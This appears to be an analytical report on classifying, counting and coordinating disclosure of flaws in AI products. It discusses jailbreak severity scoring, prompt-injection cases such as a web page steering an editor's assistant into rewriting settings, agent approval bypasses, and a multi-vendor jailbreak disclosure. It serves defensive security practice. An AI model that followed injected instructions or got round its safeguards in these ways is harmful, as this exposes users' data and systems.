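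For an ordinary chatbot, there is a strong argument that behaviour confined to the user's own session is not a vulnerability. A user who coaxes an offensive poem out of a chatbot has not gained access to anything, just as someone who edits a web page in their own browser has not broken into the website. Under rule 4.1.2, this has no security impact. But Google's criteria accept an injection that the victim cannot see and that changes the victim's account or belongings, so the test is whether the attack affects someone other than the attacker.

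A user may take the output outside the session, for example by obtaining working malware and attacking someone with it. Defenders of the exclusion can reply that the harm comes from how the user applies the information, as with a textbook, and that the chatbot's own security is intact. That reply gets weaker as models become able to provide things that a user could not have found elsewhere.

People also defend the exclusion by arguing that jailbreaks can never be fully fixed, and Vassilev's proof supports them. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a July 2026 commentary, points out that injection attacks on ordinary software have never gone away either, and vendors still fix them case by case. The comparison is only partly helpful, because the standard repair for SQL injection stops every wording of the attack at that place in the code. After Amazon researchers reported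 a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller model that screens requests, and it blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. This repair is useful but addresses only one technique.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

The Fable 5 jailbreak is a good reason not to ignore jailbreaks altogether. According to Resilient Cyber, the method got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. On 12 June the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended access worldwide. In its own tests, several less capable models could reproduce the same demonstrations, and it described the bypass as a borderline case of routine defensive work. Katie Moussouris, a disclosure specialist, called it "the model working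 as intended" in an interview with *The Atlantic* (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic restored access at the turn of the month, and Quartz (2026) reported the company's conclusion that the industry had no consistent way to evaluate a jailbreak.

Anthropic then published a draft scale for jailbreaks that unlock cyberattack skills, on which it had been working with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and combines four scores:

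- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different attack tasks the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

Assessors may raise the resulting level but not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops at CJS-0. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a bug that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell before anyone knew of it would have been serious, but the same jailbreak scores zero today because every scanner detects the bug.

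The best reason for classifying jailbreaks separately is that an ordinary severity score measures damage to the vulnerable system, but a jailbreak may give an attacker something new without damaging the system.

On this scale, a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero for discoverability and one that is already public gets the full score, so publishing a jailbreak can raise its severity. Publishing an ordinary vulnerability at least lets deployers know that they must install a patch, but users of a hosted model have nothing to install. The case for telling every affected model provider is therefore much stronger than the case for publishing the details. A short public warning can still help application vendors. CERT/CC published its note on two widely shared jailbreaks even though it considered them "of low severity on their own".

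Resilient Cyber's main objection is that the scale would belong to the companies whose models are being assessed. It would prefer that an independent body, such as the security foundation OWASP, own it. CNAS wants the US government to collect jailbreak reports centrally and assess their severity. Anthropic calls its scale an early draft and has invited criticism. Independent control would make the scores more credible, but a government can also misjudge a jailbreak, as the export controls showed, especially without an agreed baseline of what other models can do.

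### Four cases

These views agree more on particular cases than one would expect from the arguments. Where nobody has ruled on a case directly, the table gives the answer that follows from the published criteria.

| Case | Judge by outcome | Coordinated Flaw Disclosure | Google's bounty criteria | Separate class for jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user jailbreaks a chatbot in their own chat | Not a vulnerability | A flaw if the model card promises refusal | Out of scope; use the content channel | Report it and score what it adds for an attacker |
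| An injected document leaks another user's data | Vulnerability | Flaw | In scope, because it harms someone else | Ordinary vulnerability |
| A chatbot gives a harmful false answer | Not a vulnerability unless someone can exploit it | A flaw if it breaks a stated promise | Out of scope; use the content channel | Not covered |
| An agent runs a command its user did not approve | Vulnerability | Flaw | In scope if an outsider's text causes it | Ordinary vulnerability |

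Leaked data is the easiest case. GitLab, a platform on which companies store code and track bugs, had a vulnerability that let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. CIRCL's copy of the record, CVE-2024-3303, lists the affected versions and the releases that fixed them, as it would for any other bug. But Keller, who mentions seven issues in ChatGPT that might have leaked personal data, observes that such problems typically do not get CVE IDs because they concern a system's behaviour rather than a discrete defect that someone can patch. By the outcome test and the working group's reported conclusion, that is a poor reason to leave such problems out.

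There is also broad agreement that running a command without the required approval counts as a vulnerability, because a control the product was supposed to provide has failed. Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, a set of components for building AI agents, had a step where a person had to consent before the agent ran code. GCVE's record of CVE-2026-78379 describes a way for an attacker to bypass that step. Amazon fixed the flaw in version 0.8.5. The security company HiddenLayer lists several 2026 CVE IDs for Mistral Vibe, a coding agent whose permission checks missed parts of some commands and let those commands run without approval. In both products the defect was in ordinary code, and correcting it restored human approval without making the model any better at resisting hostile instructions.

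Failures like these are not exempt under rule 4.1.6, since a faulty consent step is a specific vulnerability in an implementation. Deliberately switching approval off is different, because CNAs should not treat an authorised user's well-documented change from the default settings as a vulnerability (4.1.3.5). They should, however, treat an insecure default as one (4.1.3).

People disagree more about the false answer. Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a customer that a cleaning product is safe to mix with bleach. The customer could be badly hurt, but no attacker is involved and the chatbot's security is unaffected, so a CVE ID would be the wrong tool. Under Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, the answer might count as an error that everyone expects from such a model, or as what Cattell and colleagues call a "not-even-once" incident, which is unacceptable the first time it happens. The classification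 would have to depend on the vendor's stated intent. A hallucination can also become a security problem if it is predictable. If a coding assistant kept recommending the same non-existent library, someone could publish malicious code under that name.

The remaining disagreement is about jailbreaks in the user's own chat, and much of it is over which channel should receive the report. Google excludes jailbreaks from its bounty but still wants to hear about them. Anthropic does not call them vulnerabilities in its software but takes reports through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties.

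### The same behaviour with and without tools

MITRE illustrates CWE-1427 with a program that uses a chatbot to explain the difference between two weaknesses. A stranger gets the chatbot to write a poem about a parrot instead. The poem is harmless, and MITRE presents it as such. If the program passed the chatbot's output to something that runs code, the same trick and the same mistake by the model could let the stranger take control of the server.

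Cattell and colleagues draw this distinction between a basic chatbot, for which prompt injection may not matter, and one with access to a user's email or calendar. Resilient Cyber applies it to jailbreaks. A customer service chatbot and a model that can change a company's live systems on its own present very different risks, even if the same technique works on both. Anthropic's four scores do not account for what a particular deployer has connected to the model.

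An application vendor can therefore create a vulnerability by connecting an unchanged model to something new. When many products share a flaw, no single severity rating will be right for all of them. A researcher can show once that a model follows hidden instructions, and the model provider can confirm it, but working out how much damage would follow in each product requires knowing what that product can read and do.

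## How many CVE IDs does a shared flaw get, and who assigns them?

The number of CVE IDs a shared flaw gets depends mainly on how many separate repairs it needs, so a flaw shared by hundreds of products may have only one ID while a flaw in five products may have five. Under the CVE Program's rules, two vulnerabilities should get separate IDs if they are "Independently Fixable", meaning that developers can repair one without repairing the other.

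An early version of this test appears in *Suggestions for Simplifying the Common Vulnerability and Exposures (CVE) Counting Method* (2016), which the research institute HSSEDI wrote for the US Department of Homeland Security. At the time, analysts grouped bugs by the type of mistake behind them, which took a lot of research, and security specialists disagreed about what the types were. HSSEDI expected the new test to cut the time spent on each ID by about 10 per cent. The current rules still treat two errors as one vulnerability if one can occur only when the other does (4.1.10).

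### The counting rules

If several products are vulnerable because they contain the same code, they share one ID (4.2.13). If they do not share the code, each should get its own ID, even when their developers made the same mistake.

Flaws involving a protocol are harder to count. Rule 4.2.14 covers products that are vulnerable because they use another product's functions or follow its specification. If this can be done securely, the CNA must give a separate ID to each product known to do it insecurely. If it can't, the flaw is in the specification, and one ID covers every product that follows it.

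Rule 4.1.11 prevents double counting. When an application vendor replaces a faulty library with a repaired version, the update does not count as a new vulnerability in the application. The vendor's advisory should cite the library's CVE ID so customers can see which vulnerability the update fixes.

CNAs often cannot answer these questions with confidence, and the rules set defaults for uncertain cases. A CNA that is unsure whether two issues need separate fixes should assign one ID (4.2.12). But if it is unsure whether products share code, or whether a specification can be used securely, it should assign several. Uncertainty therefore tends to increase the number of IDs for flaws in many products.

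### A worked count

Suppose a researcher finds weaknesses in 47 AI products. Forty are apps that contain the same flawed library. Two are frameworks whose developers made the same mistake in their own code. The other five implement a connection protocol insecurely.

The library gets one ID, and the two frameworks get one each. The five protocol products also get one each if the protocol can be used securely, for a total of eight IDs. If it cannot, they share one, and the total is four.

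| Products | IDs | What a deployer learns | What the deployer still has to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 apps with one flawed library | 1 | Which versions of the library are faulty | Whether their app contains the library, and which release of the app has the repaired version |
| 2 frameworks with the same mistake | 2 | Which versions of each framework are faulty | Whether other frameworks have the same problem |
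| 5 products, if the protocol has a secure use | 5 | Which products use the protocol insecurely | Whether a product without an ID is safe or nobody has checked it |
| 5 products, if it has no secure use | 1 | That every product following the protocol is suspect | Which of their products follow it, and what each vendor is doing about it |

One judgement about the protocol halves the number of CVE IDs, although the same 47 products are vulnerable either way. The single ID for the protocol is arguably the more serious warning, because it also applies to products the researcher never examined.

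The total could also be much higher. If 40 people each reported one app, and no CNA traced the problem to the library, the rule for doubtful cases would produce 40 IDs instead of one, bringing the total to 47. HSSEDI warned that duplicates make users spend time on vulnerabilities they have already dealt with, and more time when someone later merges the records. A company running three of the apps would get three apparently unrelated alerts, but each would name an app the company recognised, whereas the correct single ID names a library it may never have heard of.

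A deployer who knows that an app contains the library still cannot be sure the app is vulnerable, because the app may never use the faulty part. The CVE Program's May 2026 newsletter, *CVE Announce*, described a pilot to address this, in which suppliers that are CNAs add information to CVE records about how the flaw affects their own products. This could help deployers considerably, but small application vendors are less likely to be CNAs.

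For the same reason, the number of CVE IDs is a poor measure of how many products are vulnerable. *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reports that more than 67,000 CVE IDs had been published by mid-September 2026, with 96,000 forecast by the end of the year. A record for a library used in thousands of apps adds one to that total, the same as a record for one obscure app.

Real protocol flaws are harder to classify than the invented one. *The CVE program's new rules* (2024), a commentary from the code-scanning company Semgrep, compares two flaws involving HTTP/2, a protocol that web browsers and servers use to communicate. Rapid Reset got one ID for the protocol, while CNAs gave CONTINUATION Flood dozens of IDs for individual products and none for the protocol. Yet according to Semgrep, neither flaw affected every use of HTTP/2, and no single fix solved either. Both cases predate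 the rules' current wording, though the older rules had similar provisions.

Semgrep blames the vagueness of "Independently Fixable". A protocol change might in theory fix every product, but if nobody expects that change soon, each vendor has to write its own fix. It is unclear whether this counts as one possible fix or dozens. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, a CNA for one programming community, interprets the term in its checklist, *CVE criteria*, to mean that a change to the affected product itself can solve the problem. That reading would favour separate IDs for many protocol flaws. It also differs from HSSEDI's test, which was whether developers could fix one vulnerability without fixing another.

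### First refusal and the 72-hour limit

The CNA with the most appropriate scope gets the first chance to assign an ID, which the rules call a right of first refusal (4.2.1). That CNA is often the vendor. In the worked example, it would be the library's maintainers, if they are a CNA. If one of the 40 app vendors is a CNA and learns of the flaw first, it must notify the maintainers and let them assign the ID (4.2.16.6). Otherwise, several app vendors might each assign a separate ID to the same flaw.

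Once a vulnerability is public, the CNA with the right of first refusal has 72 hours to respond. If it declines or does not answer, the decision passes to a Root, an organisation that supervises a group of CNAs. If the Root agrees there is a vulnerability, it must have another CNA assign an ID within 72 hours of learning of the refusal. The process can take about six days, during which attackers can read about the flaw and defenders have no common name for it.

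Before publication, the CNA only has to answer in a "timely manner", with no 72-hour limit. A reporter who wants an ID quickly may therefore be tempted to publish early, which defeats the purpose of an embargo. If the vendor accepts that the vulnerability exists but does not want to assign it an ID, the reporter can go to a CNA of last resort, which handles cases that no other CNA covers. If the vendor says there is no vulnerability, the reporter has to use the dispute process.

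Since August 2026, CNAs have also had to offer a way to request an ID without terms that restrict its assignment or publication (3.2.4.2). A vendor that takes requests only through a bug bounty with a strict confidentiality clause could lose its right of first refusal.

Many small AI vendors and open-source projects are not CNAs, so their vulnerabilities often go to MITRE, the non-profit that runs the CVE Program and acts as a CNA of last resort. MITRE tends to cover many vulnerabilities briefly rather than add a severity score and weakness type to every record, though it may do more for widely used software. A CNA of last resort may also save effort by not notifying vendors outside the programme (2.4.3), so a small vendor could first learn about a vulnerability in its own product from the public CVE list.

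Several CNAs may have a claim to assign the ID for a shared flaw. For example, two vendors that use the same library may both be CNAs, and so may the company that found the flaw. They should agree on who will assign the ID. If they cannot, the lowest body in the hierarchy that supervises all of them must decide (4.2.16.5). CNAs should also ask whether the person requesting an ID has already requested one from another CNA.

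Anyone can dispute a decision about whether a vulnerability exists, how many IDs it needs or what the record contains (4.6). CNAs should try to settle the matter with those involved before anyone starts the programme's formal dispute procedure. A disputed record can stay public with a "disputed" tag and an explanation.

### The Model Context Protocol dispute

An application that uses the Model Context Protocol can start a server on the same computer by running a command listed in its settings. The two programs then exchange text through standard input and output (STDIO). Anyone who can change the settings can choose which command the computer runs.

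In April 2026, OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* called this a critical vulnerability in the protocol's official software kits. The company reported running commands on six live production platforms and estimated that up to 200,000 server instances were vulnerable. It proposed that the kits allow only approved commands, or only commands declared in advance in a manifest. Either change would protect every product that used the updated kits.

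Anthropic declined to change the protocol. OX Security says Anthropic called the behaviour "expected", described the STDIO design as a secure default and said developers were responsible for checking the input. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* notes that "expected" is the only word Anthropic itself put on the record. bdtechtalks's *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)* reports that Microsoft and LangChain, which makes a framework for AI applications, gave similar answers, arguing that a universal standard has to leave developers free to decide what to run.

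VentureBeat considers both positions technically coherent. The best argument against OX's proposal is that filtering the commands would either break the connection method or move the attack one layer down, since an approved program can still do harm if an attacker controls its input. OX answers that 200,000 developers will not all check their input correctly.

The CVE rules apply a narrower test, whether the protocol can be used securely. It probably can, since OX itself advises developers to keep outsiders' input away from the setting or to let that input select only from trusted commands, and some vendors have patched their products without a change to the protocol. Under rule 4.2.14, each vulnerable product should then have its own ID, and OX's table of results does list IDs by product. OX may still be right that the design makes mistakes likely, but the number of developers who make them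 doesn't affect how the rule applies.

HSSEDI discussed a very similar case in 2016. The C function strcpy copies text without checking whether it will fit, and programmers often misuse it. Under the language's security model, programmers are responsible for checking the text first, so the vulnerability belongs to the program that omits the check. HSSEDI observed that a CNA has to know who is responsible for the check before it can decide how many IDs to assign, and that interested parties often disagree.

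It is also unclear which CNA would have had first refusal on an ID for the protocol. Anthropic did not become a CNA until July 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability* notes that Anthropic had transferred the protocol to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025.

OX's table marks three of its ten products as patched (LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT), six as reported and one, Upsonic, with a warning. Bisheng and Jaaz have the same ID, CVE-2026-33224, so the table contains only nine different IDs. The duplicate is probably a misprint, because a shared ID would imply shared vulnerable code, and OX lists Bisheng as patched but Jaaz only as reported. Anyone who looked up Jaaz by that ID could easily conclude that it had a fix.

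Several of the products also have weaknesses of their own, which needed separate CVE IDs whether or not the protocol itself is considered flawed. Upsonic had a list of allowed commands that an attacker could get around. The coding tool Windsurf was the only editor in which OX's attack needed no action from the user. A malicious web page could lead Windsurf's assistant to change the settings, and Windsurf then ran the new command without asking.

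When each product gets its own CVE ID, products without one are easy to overlook. OX counted more than 200 affected open-source projects and made over 30 disclosures, far more than the table covers. It also described Cursor, VS Code, Claude Code and Gemini-CLI as vulnerable, but none appears in the table. A single ID for the protocol would have prompted deployers to check all these products, though it would also have alerted people whose products used the protocol safely.

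### Separate IDs for copied code

The counting rules work less well for copied code. In the ShadowMQ case, Llama Stack, TensorRT-LLM, vLLM and Modular's Max Server got separate IDs between October 2024 and November 2025 for loading messages in the same unsafe way. Separate IDs are easy to justify for Llama Stack and TensorRT-LLM, since there is little evidence that either copied the code. But Modular had borrowed from vLLM, and rule 4.2.13 forbids a second ID when products "share the vulnerable code".

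The number of CVE IDs depends on whether the products include the same library or contain separate copies of the flawed code. When 40 apps include one library, its maintainers can fix the flaw for all of them with one repair. In the ShadowMQ case, each copy needed its own repair, so the copies are independently fixable, which favours separate IDs (4.2.11). HSSEDI asked in 2016 how much a product had to change before it counted as a different codebase, and the current rules still do not define this.

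Separate IDs were probably more useful to deployers. TensorRT-LLM's users had a new version to install, while anyone still on vLLM's old engine had only a workaround. A single record would have had to combine those instructions. But someone who read the Llama Stack record in 2024 had no reason to expect a related one for vLLM the following May. The rules recommend that CNAs explain how IDs are related when this is useful (4.1.14). A sentence naming the project the code came from would be enough for most readers.

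CNAs don't usually have much time to trace copies. In 2016 the programme's analysts allowed about five minutes to look for each missing piece of information. HSSEDI estimated that its simpler process would miss about six code relationships a year and considered this a low risk. That estimate is much too low for AI products now, given the millions of copied agent skills that Seddik traced.

### AI companies that number their own vulnerabilities

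OpenAI (2025) published its CVE assignment policy on 20 November 2025. As a CNA for its own products, it generally assigns IDs to vulnerabilities in software it distributes, including those that users must act to fix, but generally not to problems on its own servers. The vulnerability must be exploitable and important, which rules out misconfigurations, purely informational findings and fixes that only add a layer of defence. The policy also excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations.

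A researcher who reports a serious enough flaw in an OpenAI program installed on people's computers can expect a CVE ID. OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports within three business days. It often reserves an ID once it has confirmed the flaw and begun work on a fix, and the ID stays private until disclosure. An equally serious flaw in a service on OpenAI's servers will probably get no ID, though the researcher may still receive credit or a bounty.

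This policy is in tension with the programme's rules. CNAs must not refuse an ID solely because a product runs in the cloud (4.2.3). OpenAI could reply that its test is whether users need to act, and the policy's wording allows exceptions. But the rules also recommend disclosing any vulnerability that could cause significant harm and assigning it an ID, even if only the vendor can fix it (4.2.2.2).

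Anthropic became the 282nd CNA in the United States on 28 July 2026 (Callahan, 2026, *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery*). Microsoft, Google, Meta and NVIDIA, which also make AI products, were CNAs well before then. In April, Lindsey Cerkovnik of CISA, which funds the CVE programme, said that AI companies "should be better represented" (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026, *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*). The programme had 502 CNAs for all kinds of software at the end of March, so most small companies that build on other people's models are presumably not CNAs. A separate pilot concerns AI companies that find flaws in other vendors' products (CVE Program, *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*).

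Letting vendors assign CVE IDs to their own vulnerabilities creates a conflict of interest. Kapko (2026), in *Flock can now issue CVEs for its own products*, asks whether people should trust a maker of surveillance cameras and licence plate readers with this power. A vendor knows its code best and can usually tell which of its products share a faulty component, but it may prefer fewer public vulnerabilities. The rules partly address this conflict. Other CNAs should accept a supplier's statement that a vulnerability exists (4.1.1), but they need not accept its denial. A Root can overrule a vendor's refusal to assign an ID once the flaw is public, provided that someone outside the company knows about it.

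### Flaws that never get a name

A vendor can repair a hosted service without telling anyone. In 2016, the CVE Program did not give IDs to flaws in products that existed only as online services. HSSEDI explained that there is little need for a common name when only the vendor can act. The programme now accepts such flaws and has a tag, "exclusively-hosted-service", for records that cover only hosted services, but assigning an ID is still only a recommendation.

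HSSEDI's reasoning works less well for shared flaws. Suppose two companies run hosted chatbots that lack the same permission check. If the first company fixes its chatbot and publishes nothing, its customers are safe from then on, but the second company gets no warning. The first company's customers also have no reason to ask whether anyone read their data before the fix. Nobody knows how often this happens, since a silent fix usually leaves no public trace.

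Flaws that a vendor finds itself often have no ID either. OpenAI's policy covers only vulnerabilities discovered outside its standard internal processes, and Semgrep notes that the CVE Program does not expect organisations to request IDs for internal discoveries. This saves paperwork for bugs in one product, but the missing ID matters more when the bug came from copied code, because the vendor's engineers may be the only people who know that the other copies are vulnerable.

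Some vendors decline to assign an ID to a known flaw, for instance because they consider the behaviour intended or no longer support the product. Under the rules, however, CNAs should assign IDs even to vulnerabilities in retired products, and mark the record if no fix will come (4.2.17.1). So Anthropic's decision not to patch its archived SQLite server would not have ruled out an ID, which could have alerted the owners of the forks.

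Software that was never publicly available generally should not get an ID (4.2.10). If a hospital builds an internal assistant from a copied agent skill that has a flaw, the public record will at best name the original skill, so someone at the hospital has to remember where the code came from to know that the record applies to its assistant.

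## How is a flaw disclosed to many vendors at once?

Multi-party disclosure is coordinated disclosure of one flaw to several vendors at once. It has the same stages as the libcurl case, from private report to public advisory, but someone has to identify the vendors and keep them all on one timetable. The main written advice is FIRST's *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020). FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, produced the guidelines with a US government agency because existing standards dealt mainly with one reporter and one vendor. CERT/CC's online guide covers the same process from a coordinator's perspective. *Designing Vultron* (Householder, 2022) goes further and proposes a protocol that sets formal rules for the process. CERT/CC now publishes the protocol online.

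### Finding the vendors

A reporter who finds a flaw in one product often cannot tell which other vendors' products share it. FIRST describes a common failure in which the reporter tells one vendor about a flaw in a shared component and the other vendors never hear of it. The vendor that received the report can prevent this by passing it to the component's maintainers or to a coordinator. FIRST also wants vendors to keep a list of the outside components in their products and to identify their upstream and downstream contacts in advance. With AI flaws, the reporter or coordinator usually has to compile a list of affected vendors alone, since Longpre and colleagues found that recipients do not forward reports by default.

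Companies that make competing products, which FIRST calls peer vendors, have a poor record of warning each other. Httpoxy, a flaw in how many web servers pass data to other programs, was first discovered in 2001 and rediscovered repeatedly over the next 15 years, but nobody investigated the range of similar products until an exploit turned up in real attacks in 2016. CNAs then assigned it 14 CVE IDs. FIRST suggests that such delays may happen because vendors don't know which peers use the same technology, don't recognise the problem as a vulnerability, or keep quiet for a competitive advantage.

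The list of vendors can be very long. CERT/CC's *Multiparty CVD* describes a case in which more than 23,000 Android apps were vulnerable to interception of their encrypted connections, partly because developers had made the same errors in parallel. CERT/CC coordinated with thousands of vendors. According to its *Maintaining Pre-Disclosure Secrecy*, CERT/CC also notified 1,643 vendors about vulnerabilities in the Log4j library, including Log4Shell, and is "reasonably certain that we missed more than a few".

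A message to a company may also fail to reach anyone who can act on it. In a 2016 study quoted by CERT/CC, Stock, Pellegrino and Rossow tried to warn website operators about vulnerabilities on a large scale and concluded that finding contacts was still the main obstacle.

### Whom to tell first

The order of notification depends on who can write the fix. For a faulty library, that is its maintainers, and CERT/CC recommends telling them early and downstream vendors and deployers later. This upstream-first approach limits how many people know about the flaw while the maintainers work on the fix.

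Downstream vendors get less time than the originator of the flawed code to prepare a fix. The originator usually wants to announce a patch as soon as it is ready, and CERT/CC warns that this can increase the risk to users of downstream products. An attacker who reads a library's patch can work out the flaw and look for products that still contain the old version. CERT/CC suggests that the originator extend the embargo so that downstream vendors can build the fix into their own products, but this works well only if the originator knows who most of those vendors are, which the maintainers of an open-source AI framework usually don't.

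Notifying every vendor at once suits flaws that each must repair separately, such as a jailbreak that works on several companies' models. There is no common patch to wait for, and telling one competitor before another would be hard to justify. But any vendor could leak the flaw from the first day, and the slowest one tends to determine the disclosure date. Vendors that finish early must either hold back a working fix, which leaves their own users exposed, or release it and risk revealing the flaw in everyone else's product.

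A case can need both approaches. If five companies have each implemented a protocol insecurely, all five need the report at once, and each may then have its own downstream vendors to tell. CERT/CC says the disclosure of flaws that researchers found in 2002 in SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment, is still among the most complex it has coordinated.

Deciding when to notify deployers is harder. CERT/CC sometimes notifies large service providers early if they can protect themselves before a patch exists. It then has to explain why one provider got a warning and its rival did not. A company that runs an AI assistant for millions of people could reasonably argue that it needs to know before a small application vendor does, and so could a hospital with a few hundred users.

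### Agreeing on an embargo

CERT/CC's *Adding Participants to an Embargoed Case*, part of the Vultron rules, advises settling an embargo with a small group first, because three parties can agree on a date more easily than thirty. When the group invites another vendor, it proposes the existing embargo and should withhold the report until the vendor accepts. The vendor can ask for a different date afterwards.

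If participants propose different end dates for the embargo, they should accept the earliest and treat the others as proposed revisions. For example, if a library's maintainers want 30 days and an application vendor wants 90, a 30-day embargo begins immediately, and the vendor has to persuade the others to extend it. The group then has an agreement even if the negotiation later fails.

Some vendors have a policy of publishing sooner than the others would like. *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from CERT/CC, gives the example of a vendor that always publishes within seven days of being told about a flaw, when the embargo has three weeks left. The group can shorten the embargo, ask the vendor to accept the longer one, or wait two weeks before telling it. The group can also leave the vendor out until publication, but CERT/CC considers this nearly always the worst choice.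 The same reasoning applies to a vendor known for leaks, or one whose government requires it to hand over vulnerability reports.

These rules work less well for small AI companies. If a stranger asks a start-up without a security team to promise secrecy about a problem before describing it, the start-up could easily take the request for a scam. A coordinator with a recognised name probably helps.

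An embargo is also voluntary. A participant may leave at any time, although CERT/CC notes that one departure does not by itself end the embargo for everyone else. The main sanction is that other participants may refuse to work with the offender again. CERT/CC compares this to the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a player who cheats in one round can expect the other to stop cooperating in the next. This should deter a large model provider, which will be in many future cases, more than an application vendor that may never be in another. Legally binding agreements are possible, but CERT/CC says it is often not feasible to get every party to sign one, and a vendor's own confidentiality terms may stop a reporter from telling the other vendors.

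### From the first notice to publication

Once vendors have the report, they work at different speeds. One may have a patch ready while another is still trying to reproduce the flaw, and a third may have closed the report as invalid. A coordinator who records only "notified" and "fixed" would miss most of these differences. Householder models each participant's progress with three linked records, for the report, the embargo and the state of the case. Carnegie Mellon University's *Vultron Update* (2023) divides report handling into intake, validation, prioritisation, action and closure.

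Communication is easier through a central coordinator. If a reporter and seven vendors all wrote to one another directly, there would be 28 pairs of correspondents, compared with eight if each wrote only to the coordinator. When several coordinators are involved, FIRST recommends that they choose one as lead.

The vendors then agree on a date and publish their advisories together, using the same CVE ID where they share unmodified code. FIRST also describes a partial announcement before the fix, which it says is common when many vendors are affected and secrecy is hard to maintain. This notice can name the product, the worst possible effect and where the full advisory will appear, but it gives no clue to how an attack would work. On 28 April 2016, the maintainers of the encryption library OpenSSL announced that they would release fixes for several serious flaws on 3 May. Downstream vendors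 had five days to find which of their products used OpenSSL and prepare staff.

News of a vulnerability sometimes leaks before the embargo ends. CERT/CC's *Intentional or Accidental Leaks* gives everyday causes, such as an email copied to the wrong person or someone talking too much at a conference. Even a hint that a component has a vulnerability may be enough for a determined attacker to find it, so a partial leak is a reason to consider publishing sooner. Once the vulnerability is public, or attackers are using it, the embargo has effectively ended. Everyone should then publish whatever advice they have, even if it is only a vendor's confirmation that it is working on the problem. Red Hat's *Security embargoes* describes the same practice at a large Linux vendor.

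FIRST and CERT/CC differ slightly on how to treat leakers. FIRST suggests that groups that share vulnerability information could expel a member who leaks it. CERT/CC advises against punishing leakers but accepts that others may choose not to work with them in future, which may have much the same effect.

### Two jailbreaks and eight chatbots

The clearest public example of this process for AI products is CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (VU#667211, 2025). David Kuszmar and Jacob Liddle had each reported a jailbreak that worked in almost the same form on several companies' chatbots. Kuszmar's worked on eight services, and Liddle's worked on all of those except Meta AI.

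CERT/CC notified five vendors on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March, and X, whose chatbot is Grok, on 8 April. It published the note on 25 April.

| Vendor | Notified | Days before publication | Recorded status | Statement in the vendor's entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | Unknown | None |
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | "Not Affected" by one jailbreak, unknown for the other | 27 March |
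| Meta | 18 March | 38 | Unknown | None |
| X | 8 April | 17 | Unknown | None |
| Microsoft | No entry | – | – | – |

The first five vendors got slightly more than CERT/CC's usual 45 days, but X got only 17. CERT/CC does not explain the difference. It may have learned later that Grok was affected, or had trouble finding the right contact. X could have had enough time to adjust a filter on a hosted service, but probably not to retrain a model. Microsoft's absence is stranger, because CERT/CC names Copilot among the services affected by both jailbreaks. Copilot relied heavily on OpenAI's models, so CERT/CC may have expected OpenAI to deal with the problem, but it is unclear whether anyone told Microsoft.

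DeepSeek was the only one of the seven with a statement on record. It said that the "internal parameters" and "system prompt" in the report's example were hallucinations, so no information had leaked. It considered the problem a traditional jailbreak, not an "architectural-level vulnerability", and promised to keep improving the model's protection. CERT/CC lists DeepSeek among the affected services for both jailbreaks, but DeepSeek's entry for one of them is marked "Not Affected". The label probably reflects DeepSeek's view of what counts as a vulnerability, and it is not evidence that the jailbreak failed on DeepSeek's model.

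The six vendors marked "Unknown" are harder to interpret. The same note says that "various affected vendors" had provided statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreak, which seems inconsistent with a single statement on file. CERT/CC's earlier *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) suggests an explanation. OpenAI's entry there is also marked "Unknown" and records no statement, but the same document quotes an OpenAI spokesperson and reports that the company had mitigated the problem. "Unknown" can therefore simply mean that nobody filled in the vendor's entry.

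So it would be unfair to conclude that six companies ignored CERT/CC. But the note is much less useful than an ordinary advisory, because it does not identify which vendors changed their services, when, or how well the changes worked. Someone running software with the libcurl bug can compare version numbers, whereas an application vendor that rented one of these models in April 2025 would have had to ask the provider or run its own tests.

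The earlier case also shows that disclosing a flaw to one vendor is much simpler. CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December 2024 and published on 30 January 2025, 45 days later.

### Other AI cases

CERT/CC's more recent AI notes mostly concern one product each. Its *Vulnerability Notes Database* lists 15 notes published between 25 September and 26 October 2026. Two have titles that refer to several vendors' products, and both concern software for encrypted connections. The only recognisable AI product in the 15 titles is Bisheng, a platform for building AI applications. There is little sign that notes covering several model providers have become routine, although a flaw may affect more products than the note's title indicates.

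Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms* announces FLARE-AI, which is meant to let a reporter send one report to several organisations. In the announcement, Lauren McIlvenny, who works in the Carnegie Mellon division that includes CERT/CC, calls on AI researchers to learn from the security field and change it where necessary. She compares the present stage to the earlier arrival of industrial control systems and cloud computing.

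Researchers also coordinate AI cases themselves. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested 28 models from providers including OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Mistral, xAI and Alibaba. They showed that someone watching a network could often guess the topic of an encrypted conversation with a chatbot. Most chatbots send an answer in small pieces as the model produces it, and standard encryption hides the content of the pieces but not their size or timing. The encryption was working as designed, so each provider had to change how its own service sent answers.

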